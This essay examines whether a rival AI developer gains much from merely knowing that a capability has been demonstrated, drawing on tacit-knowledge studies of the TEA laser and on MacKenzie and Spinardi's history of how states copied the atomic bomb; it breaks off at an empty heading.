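# Tacit knowledge and compute as limits on the demonstration effect in AI

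## The demonstration effect and the case against it

In AI development, the demonstration effect is the help a rival gets from learning that someone has achieved a result, as distinct from learning how they did it. When OpenAI showed in 2020 that its language model GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and pick up a new task from a few examples, other developers learned that a program could do these things, even if they never read the technical paper. They therefore had reason to think they had a fair chance of making progress if they tried to build another. A follower is a developer that tries to build a capability someone else has already demonstrated.

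People disagree about how much it helps a developer to know that another has already succeeded. Some think this knowledge is most of what a follower needs. Sceptics reply that a follower still needs skilled engineers, data and a great deal of computing power. If the demonstration effect is large, a developer that demonstrates a new capability draws in rivals even when it keeps its methods secret. If the effect is small, a lead depends on people and chips, which a company or government can at least try to keep.

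### Where the idea comes from

The idea predates modern AI and comes from discussion of the atomic bomb. In *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a chapter of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that the one secret about the bomb that the United States might have kept was that building one was possible, and that it gave this secret away to everybody. He compared scientists to codebreakers, for whom the most useful thing to know is that a message is not gibberish, since people mix in meaningless strings to waste their time. Wiener estimated that a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is already "some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer".

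Wiener's fifty per cent is a figure of speech, not a measurement. He wrote that once the world knew that the problem had an answer, other countries would need only a few years, because scientific ability and laboratory facilities were already so widely distributed. He mentions that distribution only in passing, but his conclusion doesn't follow without it.

Wiener had little patience with talk of special American "know-how", and pointed out that the bomb project had relied on a Dane, an Italian and a Hungarian, among others. But in the same chapter he describes an integral equation, of a kind he had helped to solve, that came up in three separate military projects during the war. Secrecy kept the projects apart, so each had to find the solution afresh, losing six months to a year and probably more. He added that an enemy who obtained the results could not have judged or used them without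 taking part in the unofficial talk among the people involved, which is close to what sceptics about the demonstration effect would say.

The historian of science Steven Shapin describes both the demonstration effect and its limits. He writes that Hiroshima revealed the biggest secret, that an atomic bomb was possible, and that others could then make one too if they knew what the Americans knew and deployed the same resources.

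In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) included the demonstration effect in a general catalogue of ways that true information can do harm. He distinguished a "data hazard", such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon, from an "idea hazard", where a general idea creates a risk even without a detailed specification. He wrote that the idea of a fission bomb may be all the guidance that "a suitably prepared developer requires", and that sometimes just showing that something is possible makes it more likely that someone will try to repeat it and succeed. He also described an "attention hazard", where pointing out a potent option shortens an adversary's search through countless possibilities, even if every fact about that option is already public. This fits AI rather well, because rivals have often read about the ingredients of a new system before anyone builds it, and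 lack only a reason to bet on that combination.

A good deal hangs on Bostrom's words "suitably prepared", and for a language model the preparation is fairly concrete.

### What a follower has to build

A language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes each prediction by combining the tokens' numerical codes with a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. To train the model, a developer runs text through it, compares each prediction with the token that really came next, and calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would have reduced the error. The developer's software then adjusts all the parameters slightly in those directions and repeats the process with the next batch of text.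 After enough repetitions, the model predicts well, and good prediction across a huge body of writing seems to require a lot of grammar, many facts and some ability to reason. Developers usually then train the model further on chosen examples and on feedback about its answers.

Engineers also call the parameters "weights", and use the same word for the file that holds the trained values. That file is the finished model, so someone who copies it needs almost none of the skill that went into producing it. A follower who has only seen what the model can do still has to produce its own weights.

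Compute, the amount of computing in a training run, is measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Neowin reported that DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters, of which only 37 billion are active for any one token, and that it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters, the training compute was 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The run took about two months and 2.788 million hours on GPUs, chips that carry out many such operations at once. That is equivalent to roughly 1,900 GPUs running day and night.

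Neowin reports a cost of about $5.6 million. That is almost exactly two dollars per chip-hour, so the figure seems to cover only chip time, not salaries, failed experiments or the gathering of text. Most of the know-how is in those missing items. Someone has to decide which text to keep, how much to adjust the model at each step, how to spread the work over two thousand chips without leaving many of them idle, and what to do if the error suddenly climbs in the third week.

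### The sceptical argument

No single author seems to have made the whole of the sceptical case about AI in print, so this version is a reconstruction:

1. From a demonstration, a rival learns that a capability exists and roughly how hard it was to reach.
2. To build the capability, the rival needs know-how, data and compute.
3. The demonstration supplies none of these.
4. So the demonstration saves the rival little.

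Parts of this argument are easy to find. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a state-of-the-art general-purpose model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in data, compute and talent. These costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest training runs will pass $1 billion by 2027. The report concludes that independent scientific replication is unaffordable. However, this conclusion concerns outside researchers' ability to check what companies do, and a rival company may be able to afford what a university cannot. *Can transformative AI shape a new age for our civilization?* (2024) is closer to the sceptic's second step. It lists scarce specialists, closed datasets and expensive computing as barriers to newcomers, and adds that even inside large organisations only a few experts can build the most advanced models.

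According to Windows Central, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was asked at a 2023 session with Indian investors about startups with perhaps $10 million to spend. He answered that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models", but added that it was their job to try anyway. He had an obvious interest in discouraging them, and by January 2025 he called it invigorating to have DeepSeek as a new competitor.

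The first two steps of the argument look sound. The third holds for know-how almost by definition, since the demonstration effect excludes any account of how the result was achieved. It is weaker for compute, because a board that would never buy thousands of chips on a hunch may buy them to catch up with a competitor. The main problem is in the last step, where "saves little" could refer to whether a rival decides to try, how long the attempt takes, or how good the result is.

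An example with invented numbers shows how a demonstration can affect a rival's decision to try. Suppose a capability would earn the rival $1 billion and an attempt costs $200 million. Before anyone has shown the capability, the rival sees a one in five chance that present methods can reach it, and gives its own team an even chance of success if they can. The attempt is then worth 0.2 × 0.5 × $1 billion, or $100 million, and the rival stays out. A demonstration raises the 0.2 to 1, so the attempt is worth $500 million and the rival goes in, although it has gained no know-how, data or chips. If its team had only a one in ten chance of success, the attempt would be worth just $100 million even after the demonstration, and the rival would still stay out. Because the two probabilities multiply, a demonstration can persuade a strong rival to try without changing a weak rival's decision.

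The sceptic has a better case on the lag, the time between a capability's first appearance and a follower's matching it. A follower who knows that the goal is reachable spends less time wondering whether it is, and perhaps abandons some dead ends sooner, but still has to collect data, obtain chips and wait for the training run to finish. How much time the follower saves depends on how the original developer's time was divided between searching and building, and there is no reason to expect the same split in every project.

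A follower that has only a demonstration can aim only at matching, which means reaching the same performance by any design. Replication means deliberately rebuilding a particular model with the same design and performance, so it requires some account of the design. The demonstration does give the follower a standard for judging its own work, which matters more than one might expect.

### Tacit and explicit knowledge

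Know-how is the hardest of the sceptic's three ingredients to define. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan 2007), an article on how states acquire nuclear expertise, takes its definitions from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who studied why the bomb was hard to copy. Explicit knowledge is what people can put into words or symbols, and can therefore store, copy and pass on in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", so people acquire it mainly through practice and personal contact. This definition covers two very different kinds of knowledge, details that nobody bothered to write down and skills that nobody could write down.

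The idea of tacit knowledge goes back to Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, who wrote in 1966 that "we know more than we can tell". *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) argues, with some justification, that he never fully explained why we cannot tell all that we know.

In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) applied the idea of tacit knowledge to laboratory science. He held that all knowledge, however pure, rests partly on tacit rules, and gave school algebra as an example. A pupil can say which week a teacher taught him to solve equations, but not which week he learned that "x" means the same in chalk as in print, or on a Tuesday as on a Monday. No list of such rules would ever be complete. Collins argued that this kind of learning is more like picking up a language than receiving items of information.

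His case study was the "transversely excited atmospheric pressure" laser, or TEA laser. In the late 1960s laboratories in many countries were trying to get more power out of gas lasers by raising the pressure of the gas, but at higher pressures the electrical discharge tends to collapse into an arc instead of spreading evenly. Nobody had announced success above about half an atmosphere until early 1970, when a Canadian defence laboratory unveiled the TEA laser. It used pulses too short for an arc to form and sent the discharge across the laser's axis. The laboratory had had one working since early 1968 but had kept it classified for two years.

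The case shows the role of know-how unusually clearly because money was barely an obstacle. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and any laser laboratory already owned many of the expensive items. Someone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. Success was also easy to recognise, since the device either produced a beam or did not.

Collins found that no scientist built the laser from published or other written sources alone, according to a passage from his 1985 book *Changing Order* quoted in the online essay *Collins*. Everyone who succeeded had learned something essential through personal contact, and a "middle man" who had not built a laser himself was no use as an informant. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explained one reason. The wire between a large capacitor and the top electrode had to be short, because a long wire has too much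 inductance (resistance to rapid changes in current) for the laser to work. Visitors to a working laboratory saw an elaborate metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode. People working from a circuit diagram put the capacitor on the bench because it was heavy, and built something that looked like a laser but produced no beam.

This strongly supports the sceptic, since these laboratories had good published descriptions, which are far more than a demonstration, and still failed. But by 1974, Collins reported, many laboratories had produced versions of their own and two or three firms were selling them. Lack of know-how delayed people until they could visit or talk to someone who had it, and in this field they generally could. The delay could be much longer where contact was poorer. Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, described Russian measurements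 of how slowly a vibrating piece of sapphire loses energy, which Western scientists took about twenty years to repeat, partly because they lacked tacit knowledge.

The demonstration did help the laser builders, because it showed them what a working laser could do. Collins also studied physicists who were building gravitational-wave detectors at a time when nobody had an accepted detection. They could not agree on whether a working detector should be registering anything, so they could not tell a broken instrument from a sound one. A working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke, so someone whose copy failed knew that the fault was in the copy and had a reason to keep looking for it or to ask for help. An AI developer whose model falls short of one that a rival has already shown is in much the same position as the laser builders.

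In later work Collins divided tacit knowledge into kinds, and the kind affects how long a follower should expect to be delayed. The kind he called relational is unwritten only because people keep it secret or don't realise that anyone else needs it. The length of the capacitor lead seems to be an example, since one sentence would have conveyed it. Followers can also find such things out for themselves, though mistakes may set them back. Carrigan tells of Iranian engineers who lost a number of centrifuges, and probably weeks of work, before they realised that technicians assembling them without gloves were leaving enough sweat behind to unbalance the rotors.

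Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as riding a bicycle. Collins thought that the physics of cycling can in principle be fully explained, but that people cannot compute fast enough to ride by the rules. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* disagrees. It notes that engineers spent decades trying and failing to write expert knowledge down as rules, and infers that the obstacle is structural, not a matter of quantity. The inference seems too quick, because one would also expect a long failure if there were simply too much to write down. Either way, bodily skill probably matters less in training a model than in machining a weapon part, since most of the work of training happens at a keyboard.

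The third kind is collective, and belongs to a community more than to any of its members. Taber (2013), reviewing Collins's book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, reports that it includes the craft knowledge that sometimes fails to pass between laboratories unless people move too. That fits a little awkwardly with the example of the capacitor lead, though one laboratory may well depend on more than one kind of knowledge. In an example closer to AI, Collins and a co-author, Thorne, argued in 2026 that scientists decide which papers to take seriously using judgement formed by talking within small, closed groups of experts, according to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026). If AI research works the same way, a follower could read everything its rivals publish and still not know which results to build on. One well-placed recruit could bring many unwritten details about a training run, but to get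 this kind of judgement a follower might have to hire much of the team or spend years developing its own.

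## MacKenzie and Spinardi on why the atomic bomb was hard to copy

Copying a gas laser cost a laboratory a couple of thousand pounds, while governments spent enormous sums on copying the atomic bomb, even though some of them had stolen documents or veterans of the original project to help. MacKenzie and Spinardi drew on that history in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They argued that tacit knowledge is crucial to building nuclear weapons, so people could in a sense "uninvent" them. MacKenzie reprinted the paper as a chapter in *Knowing Machines*, a collection of essays on technical change.

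### The idea of uninvention

MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that the usual view, that the bomb is here to stay, assumes that everything a builder needs is explicit knowledge. One group of American defence scholars compared the bomb to the discovery of fire, which nobody can undo. MacKenzie and Spinardi agreed that explicit knowledge is very hard to lose once enough copies exist, and that much of the explicit knowledge about nuclear weapons is now irrevocably public. Undergraduates at Princeton and MIT have reportedly drafted roughly feasible designs from unclassified documents alone.

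Tacit knowledge exists only in people, so it disappears if they retire or die without training successors. If every country stopped designing and making nuclear weapons for about two generations, the drawings, reports and perhaps some hardware would survive, but nobody would have the skills that go with them. A country that wanted the bomb back would have to reinvent it, which might be no easier than the first time. MacKenzie and Spinardi compared this to making flint tools. Some archaeologists believe they have recovered the lost skill, but they had no instructions to follow and cannot be sure they work the stone as Stone Age people did.

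The argument applies to rivals as well as to disarmament. A country that has forgotten how to build a bomb is in much the same position as one that never knew, since both may have the documents but lack people with the tacit knowledge. So if losing tacit knowledge could make uninvention possible, lacking it should also have slowed the countries that tried to follow the United States. Disarmament scholars still use the idea. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, lists the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

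MacKenzie and Spinardi drew their evidence from the history of the first bomb project, interviews with weapons designers, and the record of later programmes in other countries.

### Los Alamos

By early 1943 physicists had essentially worked out the idea of the bomb. That April Robert Serber summarised this knowledge in five lectures to the first recruits at Los Alamos, the new weapons laboratory in New Mexico. MacKenzie and Spinardi treated the lectures as a record of the explicit knowledge available at the start, and asked how much more the laboratory had to do.

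Several of the physicists best placed to judge had expected designing the bomb to take very little work. Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, warned his friend Edward Teller not to join the laboratory, because building a bomb would be easy once somebody had produced the plutonium. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the laboratory, wrote in May 1942 that three experienced men and perhaps three younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. That autumn, the physicist John Manley planned a laboratory of eighteen physicists, twenty assistants and five secretaries, and Oppenheimer enlarged the plan only slightly.

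Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, nearly eighty times the physicists and assistants in Manley's plan. Part of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium at Los Alamos instead of beside the reactors that produced it. But the staff also kept finding that practical jobs they had thought simple were difficult. The physicists had assumed they could buy one major component from the military, but they designed and tested most of it themselves. They hired an entomologist and other biologists because they needed people used to handling very small samples. In the first half of 1944 they found that plutonium from the production reactors behaved differently from the tiny quantities they had studied earlier. That July they had to abandon one of their planned weapons, and Oppenheimer's colleagues had to talk him out of resigning.

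The laboratory's organisation changed along with the work. Manley had planned something like a large university physics department, but by the end the laboratory was giving most new recruits narrow, closely defined tasks, and its engineering division kept expanding. A group of women, many of them wives of the scientists, did the arithmetic on mechanical calculators as if on an assembly line, with one adding, another multiplying and another cubing.

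Not all of the knowledge the laboratory lacked was tacit. Some of it was fact that nobody had discovered yet, such as the behaviour of reactor plutonium, and could be written in a report once discovered. Some may already have been in metallurgy and engineering textbooks that the physicists had not thought to consult. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged this second possibility. They thought the historical record suggested otherwise, but added that historians of the project had not been investigating this question.

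The clearest sign of tacit knowledge at Los Alamos is probably how the physicists learned fluid dynamics. They knew this branch of physics less well, and according to the project's official history, their early work on it was too formal and mathematical. They were among the most talented physicists in the world and presumably had access to everything in print on the subject, but most of their intuitive understanding came from talking to Geoffrey Taylor, a highly experienced specialist who came over with the British delegation.

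### What the designers said

MacKenzie and Spinardi's second kind of evidence came from interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories, including Los Alamos and its American rival, Livermore. The researchers had no security clearance and kept to unclassified matters, so they discussed how designers work rather than particular weapons. They started with people who were well known outside the laboratories and found others through them, which tilted the sample towards senior staff. They could not ask everyone the same questions. Anyone they wanted to quote could correct or withdraw the quotation, and three people withdrew.

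Even by the late 1980s, computers had not made the designers' knowledge fully explicit. The laboratories had always had the fastest machines in the world, and they ran simulation programs, known as codes, of between 100,000 and a million lines. The physics in the codes was mostly well established, but the designers said that even the latest codes left out major pieces of physics. One designer estimated that the codes explained 95 per cent of phenomena at best, and sometimes only 50.

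The laboratories therefore tuned their codes to the results of past test explosions, and did not use a new code until it could reproduce those results. They rarely predicted a test exactly, and considered a prediction "pretty good" if the energy released came within 25 per cent of it. Sometimes a code gave the right answer and nobody knew why. That worried the designers, because a test mostly produces overall figures, which several models may fit equally well. One of those models could be badly wrong in other circumstances, and the designer would not know which.

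The designers filled this gap with what they called judgement, a feel for what will work and what won't, for which parts of a code to trust, and for how much it matters that a weapon has aged or that a factory has made it slightly differently. One designer tried to put all of it into a classified textbook and failed, because the subject was "too dynamic".

New designers acquired judgement by working alongside senior ones. Interviewees said that a recruit with the right physics background needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be properly trained, so there were never many designers. One estimate put the number of good designers in the United States at about fifty in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another interviewee thought there were about seventy in the late 1980s. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis's article in the CIA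 journal *Studies in Intelligence*, gives fifty as the figure for the height of the Cold War, apparently by mistake.

Judging a design was also a group task. Senior colleagues reviewed each design at length before it went into production, and one Livermore designer told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached a full test. This looks like the collective tacit knowledge that Collins described, which a single recruit could not have carried to a foreign programme.

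Factory workers had tacit knowledge too. Livermore told Congress in a 1987 report that the documentation had never been exact enough to guarantee that a plant could make the same weapon twice, and that workers learned to bridge the gaps in the specifications. Specifying everything would be "an infinite task", which is very close to Collins's remark about the rules of school algebra. A weapon has thousands of parts, and some inevitably pick up nicks and scratches. In the late 1980s, Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 requests a month for each type of weapon to judge whether such a defect mattered.

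In 1958 the United States stopped nuclear testing for three years. Weapons designers at the laboratories came to rely more on their calculations and to believe them more, and towards the end some senior people left. One interviewee said of the calculations that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". When testing resumed, designers lost this confidence because the calculations had severely underestimated how much certain weapons deteriorated with age. The laboratories' written knowledge had, if anything, grown during those three years, but they had lost some of their sense of when to distrust it.

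MacKenzie and Spinardi said that readers should perhaps be skeptical of this testimony, because all of it comes from people with something at stake. Some of it was part of a long campaign against a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests. It supported that campaign because a ban is dangerous if weapons depend on judgement that only testing keeps sharp. Some of it might also come from an elite trying to justify itself when its occupation was under threat. In 1993 Los Alamos brought together 22 leading current and retired members to discuss its future. One of them said that if the laboratories could not test, the country should consider giving up its ability to design weapons at all, and the record shows no dissent. This may have been honest alarm or a way to make a test ban look unthinkable.

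MacKenzie and Spinardi had two replies to the worry about motives. First, the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a test ban did not deny that tacit knowledge mattered. Second, the laboratories' computer specialists did not claim that their codes were good enough, and some gave sound reasons for thinking they were not. The second reply seems stronger, because a ban would have made the codes and the people who write them more important.

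Another limitation, harder to get round, is that nearly all the interviewees had spent their careers on highly sophisticated weapons with very little margin for error. Everyone agreed that such weapons call for experienced judgement, but one designer also said that much of the physics of simpler, bulkier weapons is "quite forgiving". A country building its first bomb would presumably start with one of those, so the interviews are better evidence about staying at the forefront of weapons design than about entering the field.

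Spinardi (1998), in *Nuclear Weapons Experts*, later argued more generally that the importance of this kind of knowledge is always open to dispute, and that people's positions on it tend to match their interests. The same caution applies to MacKenzie and Spinardi. In their 1995 paper they declined to discuss whether halting weapons design would be desirable. But in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article for the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima, they called the late 1990s a potentially unique opportunity for disarmament, which is easier to recommend if the world can forget how to make the weapons.

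### The programmes that followed

Other countries' programmes provide evidence that depends less on American designers' opinions of their own skills. If explicit knowledge were enough, a country with the nuclear material, drawings and practical instructions could build a bomb fairly easily. If tacit knowledge mattered, the country would have to repeat much of the original work, and even a deliberate copy might differ somewhat from the original. MacKenzie and Spinardi tested these expectations against the programmes in the table. The table uses their approximate dates, and the durations are calculated from those dates. The row for Iraq, which never built a bomb, was added from their account of its programme.

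| Programme | Start | First test | Years | Personal contact with an earlier design team | Tried to copy an earlier design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No evidence of it |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | No | No evidence of it |
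| Israel | about 1957, uncertain | No confirmed test; first weapon about 1968, uncertain | about 11 | Unclear | Unclear |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | about 10 | Unclear | Unclear |
| South Africa | 1971 | No confirmed test; first weapon 1979 | 8 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Pakistan | about 1974, uncertain | None by 1995, but widely thought able to build one | Unknown | Unclear | Reportedly, from China |
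| Iraq | mid-1970s | None by 1991 | Unfinished | Very little | Worked on at least five designs |

As far as anyone can tell, every follower took longer than the United States had. This is weaker evidence against the demonstration effect than it seems, because each country had to produce nuclear material as well as design a weapon (though Israel may have obtained some of its material abroad). Production usually took far more money and people than design. The American plant that separated uranium used more electricity in 1945 than the whole of Canada produced during the war. MacKenzie and Spinardi said they had no way of knowing how long design alone would have taken, and they ruled out any conclusion of the form "it takes so many years to design a bomb". The countries also differed in urgency and resources, so their case histories are more informative than the total time each one took.

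MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that the first tests of the overseas programmes all seem to have worked, which is surprising if bomb design depends on local skills that each team has to build up from nothing. Livermore, which opened in 1952, did worse, even though its cleared staff could read everything that Los Alamos had written down. Bad feeling between the two laboratories made working together difficult. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, were fizzles, the first of which left the test tower standing, and it had no success until March 1955. Dennis takes this as an excellent example of the need for tacit knowledge, but the example is weakened by Livermore's deliberate choice not to copy Los Alamos and its use of unusual materials. The overseas teams had good reason to be more cautious, because they had spent years producing the material for a single explosion.

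The Soviet programme is the best test of how far documents alone can help people copy the bomb. Klaus Fuchs was a German refugee physicist in the British mission at Los Alamos, and a Soviet spy. In June 1945, according to a newspaper article by MacKenzie and Spinardi, he handed over a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb that the Americans were about to test. Nobody from Los Alamos joined the Soviet project. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, and a few trusted colleagues received the papers later that year. They were already working on their own design, but decided that it would be safer to copy the American one.

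Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe, and Stalin gave them top priority, but they still took four years to build the bomb. When Khariton asked for seventy people to staff the design laboratory, officials asked why he needed so many, and he turned out to need many times that number. He later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work, and that his people had to do all the same calculations and experiments. Khariton had a reason to play down the spies' help, since his team's credit was at stake, but the staffing supports his account. The scientists struggled with mass production, and in 1948 the project brought in an experienced mechanical engineer as Khariton's deputy to run production. Those involved described the finished bomb as very close to the American one, with minor differences.

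Khariton had the drawings, but his team still had to set up factories, train staff and get the parts to work. A follower who had seen only a demonstration would have had much less to go on.

Besides documents, Britain had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, some in central roles, across many of its divisions. When the United States ended the collaboration in 1946, they had to leave their written records behind. They helped compile a working manual from memory, hoping it would let Britain duplicate the bomb without repeating "all the laborious Los Alamos work". Fuchs was particularly helpful. His memory of the project seemed outstanding, and unlike his colleagues he had taken papers away with him.

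The British veterans of Los Alamos could list the parts of the bomb and explain how it worked, but they were much less sure how to make the parts. None of them had been involved in all of the work, and only their American colleagues had known some of the necessary tricks. They also had to repeat experiments because the numerical results were still in New Mexico. The first plan for a British atomic research establishment, in 1944, allowed for fewer than 400 staff, including those working on reactors. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, with over 1,000 of them working on weapons alone. They spent the final year rushing frantically to meet the date set for the test.

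The British did not end up with a copy either. They wanted the security of a design known to work, but unlike the Americans, they were unwilling to let an aircraft take off with a fully assembled bomb. Worries about accidents during assembly in the air led the project's leader, William Penney, to alter the design in September 1950. Because he made the change for safety, it is little evidence of lost skills, but it does show that a small difference in intended use can undo a plan to copy something. In 1951 his team moved to a third design, which promised to work better but was more complicated and less tolerant of imperfections in the parts.

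The Soviet and British cases count against the view that missing skills were the main obstacle. Britain had veterans of the Manhattan Project, yet it took a year longer than the Soviet Union, which had none. This is probably because the Soviet project had higher priority. Stalin could direct people and factories to it as he liked, while other parts of the British state resisted releasing skilled staff and Britain had less to spend on nuclear material. Personal contact may well have saved the British some work, even though the dates don't show it.

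France and China had neither a design to copy nor, it seems, anyone who had worked on one. A few French scientists had worked on the wartime project, but on producing material, not on weapons. The French effort employed more than 750 people in 1957, not counting those who produced plutonium, and three times as many two years later. Two of its members described the bomb as largely an engineering problem. China's programme involved several hundred thousand people, including tens of thousands of peasants who learned the basics of prospecting for uranium. The Soviet Union promised the Chinese a prototype bomb in 1957 but broke the promise. It did send experts, but the Chinese remembered the two weapons designers among them as "mute monks who would read but not speak". When they left in 1960, they left behind some shredded papers, which the Chinese managed to read.

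Experience of weapons design mostly stayed within the countries that had it, but general nuclear skills spread fairly freely. A country with a "no" in the table's fifth column could therefore still have had access to general nuclear expertise. Soviet specialists, for example, trained thousands of Chinese nuclear engineers in subjects other than weapons design. Carrigan found similar foreign training in nearly every successful programme. The state relied on its own scientists and almost never recruited foreigners for significant work, but in the early years it sent some of its people to train in foreign laboratories, often under the heading of nuclear energy. Five of South Africa's laboratory heads had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States.

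Pakistan could be the most informative case, if the reports about it are true. According to American officials, China gave Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb it had successfully tested in 1966, and the Pakistanis still needed several years to master it. One official remarked that having a cookbook "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". Dennis cites later news reports that in 1982 China supplied the blueprints along with enough enriched uranium for two bombs, and judges that this did little to speed Pakistan up. If a country had both a proven design and the material, any remaining delay would be due to a lack of skill, so the case would come close to an experiment that the other cases don't provide. But it is also one of the worst documented. A source privately told MacKenzie and Spinardi that he or she doubted the account, and they had no data to check it against.

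### Iraq and bought-in equipment

The early bomb programmes had to build nearly everything themselves. By the 1980s a government could buy much of the equipment, as well as textbooks, computer programs and computers as fast as those the American laboratories had used in the early 1970s. Sociologists call such things black boxes, because the buyer can use them without knowing how to make them. If black boxes replace skills that a project would otherwise need, followers may have much less to learn. MacKenzie and Spinardi used Iraq to test this, because international inspectors examined its programme in unprecedented detail after the 1991 Gulf War.

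Iraq had money, determination, plenty of computing power and, for a country of its kind, a large technically trained workforce. Its scientists had searched the open literature thoroughly. Foreign governments blocked some of its purchases, but it bought much of what it wanted from companies in Germany, the United States, Britain and several other countries. Its bomb programme seems to have begun in the mid-1970s. By 1991 its designers had produced at least five designs, each better than the last, without settling on a final one, and Iraq did not have enough material for one bomb. David Albright and Mark Hibbs, two analysts of the programme, called the lack of skilled people its "nuclear Achilles heel".

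A lack of skill was not the only thing that delayed Iraq. In 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed the reactor from which Iraq may have meant to get its plutonium, and it had to turn to enriching uranium, which most experts consider considerably harder. Dennis notes that it chose a method the Americans had used during the war, which had given them enough for only one bomb after a year. Foreign intelligence agencies had apparently expected the Iraqis to begin where other countries had left off. The inspectors disagreed about how close Iraq had come to building a bomb. Dennis thinks that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer, but is unlikely to stop a state that has the resources and the will.

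Equipment does sometimes replace skill. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could get the reaction to work. Later, manufacturers built the procedure into a machine, and now a laboratory worker needs only to learn to use it. Iraq's purchases did not replace skill in this way, probably because no supplier sold the hardest parts of the job in finished form. The Iraqis still had to develop much of the technology themselves, with whatever metallurgists, chemists and electronics engineers they had.

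MacKenzie and Spinardi added in a note that using any bought equipment, even a pocket calculator, takes some tacit knowledge. But needing a skill does not really constrain a weapons programme if any physics or engineering graduate could be expected to have it. The same test applies to an AI developer that buys the chips for a large training run. The work certainly takes unwritten skill, but how much this constrains the developer depends mainly on how many of the engineers it could hire already have that skill.

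## What later bomb programmes gained from knowing it could be done

Sceptics about the demonstration effect get their best evidence from MacKenzie and Spinardi, who nevertheless accepted that the effect was real. They thought a later programme can learn the "hardness" of the task from an earlier one, even if it picks up none of the earlier team's skills. They compared this to learning to ride a bicycle. Watching other people ride doesn't teach a child to do it, but it shows that riding is possible. A child whose older siblings have learned is less likely to decide after a few falls that it is impossibly hard.

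The bicycle comparison is about carrying on after failure, which is a different benefit from deciding to start. Suppose a team thinks there is an even chance that a goal is reachable, and that if it is, each serious attempt has an independent one in three chance of success. The first attempt then has a 17 per cent chance of working. After three failures the team should put the chance that the goal is reachable at only 23 per cent, and the chance that the next attempt will work at about 8 per cent. A team that has seen somebody else succeed would still put it at 33 per cent. The demonstration doubled the apparent odds at the start and more than quadrupled them after three failures. (The numbers are invented, and they assume that the team is right about its own ability. A child who keeps falling off may well conclude that cycling is possible for everybody else.)

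### Governments that changed their minds

During the war, British and American physicists were confident that a bomb could be built, but most of their French, German and Soviet colleagues were not. Until 1945, the German and Soviet governments were not convinced that a bomb was feasible enough to justify spending on the American scale. That year the Soviet Union suddenly turned a modest research effort into an all-out programme. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute this partly to the demonstration and partly to the threat that Soviet leaders saw from the West. The two are hard to separate, because the explosions that showed a bomb could work also showed that a rival had one. Similarly, a company whose competitor releases a much better AI model learns what is possible and starts losing customers at the same time.

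The French case is clearer evidence of a demonstration effect because a British bomb was no threat to France. In the early post-war years, many people in France thought that only a superpower could build a bomb. The American and Soviet tests fitted that belief, but the British test of October 1952 undermined it, and in 1954 the French government committed itself to developing nuclear weapons. China's test in 1964 similarly showed developing countries that a country did not have to be highly industrialised to build a bomb. How much a demonstration helps a follower therefore seems to depend on who gives it. A small AI company probably learns more about its own chances from another small company's success than from OpenAI's.

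Dennis describes how the United States, with no earlier success to rely on, decided to build a bomb. Vannevar Bush, who took charge of American military research in June 1940, had the National Academy of Sciences set up three committees in turn to consider whether a fission weapon was practical. He went back to President Roosevelt only after the third said that one might be built in a reasonable time with a limited amount of uranium, and Roosevelt gave his initial approval in October 1941. At roughly the same time, the Germans decided not to attempt a project on that scale. Full-scale production in the United States still depended on showing that a chain reaction would take place in uranium, which Enrico Fermi's group did in December 1942. Dennis notes that anyone building a bomb now already knows it is possible.

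A demonstration does much less for a country that could not use the help. According to Dennis, the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan apparently promised Libya a complete system for producing nuclear weapons, but it is unclear who in Libya could have operated it. Libya had already bought sophisticated Western arms that nobody in its forces could use.

### One material and one design

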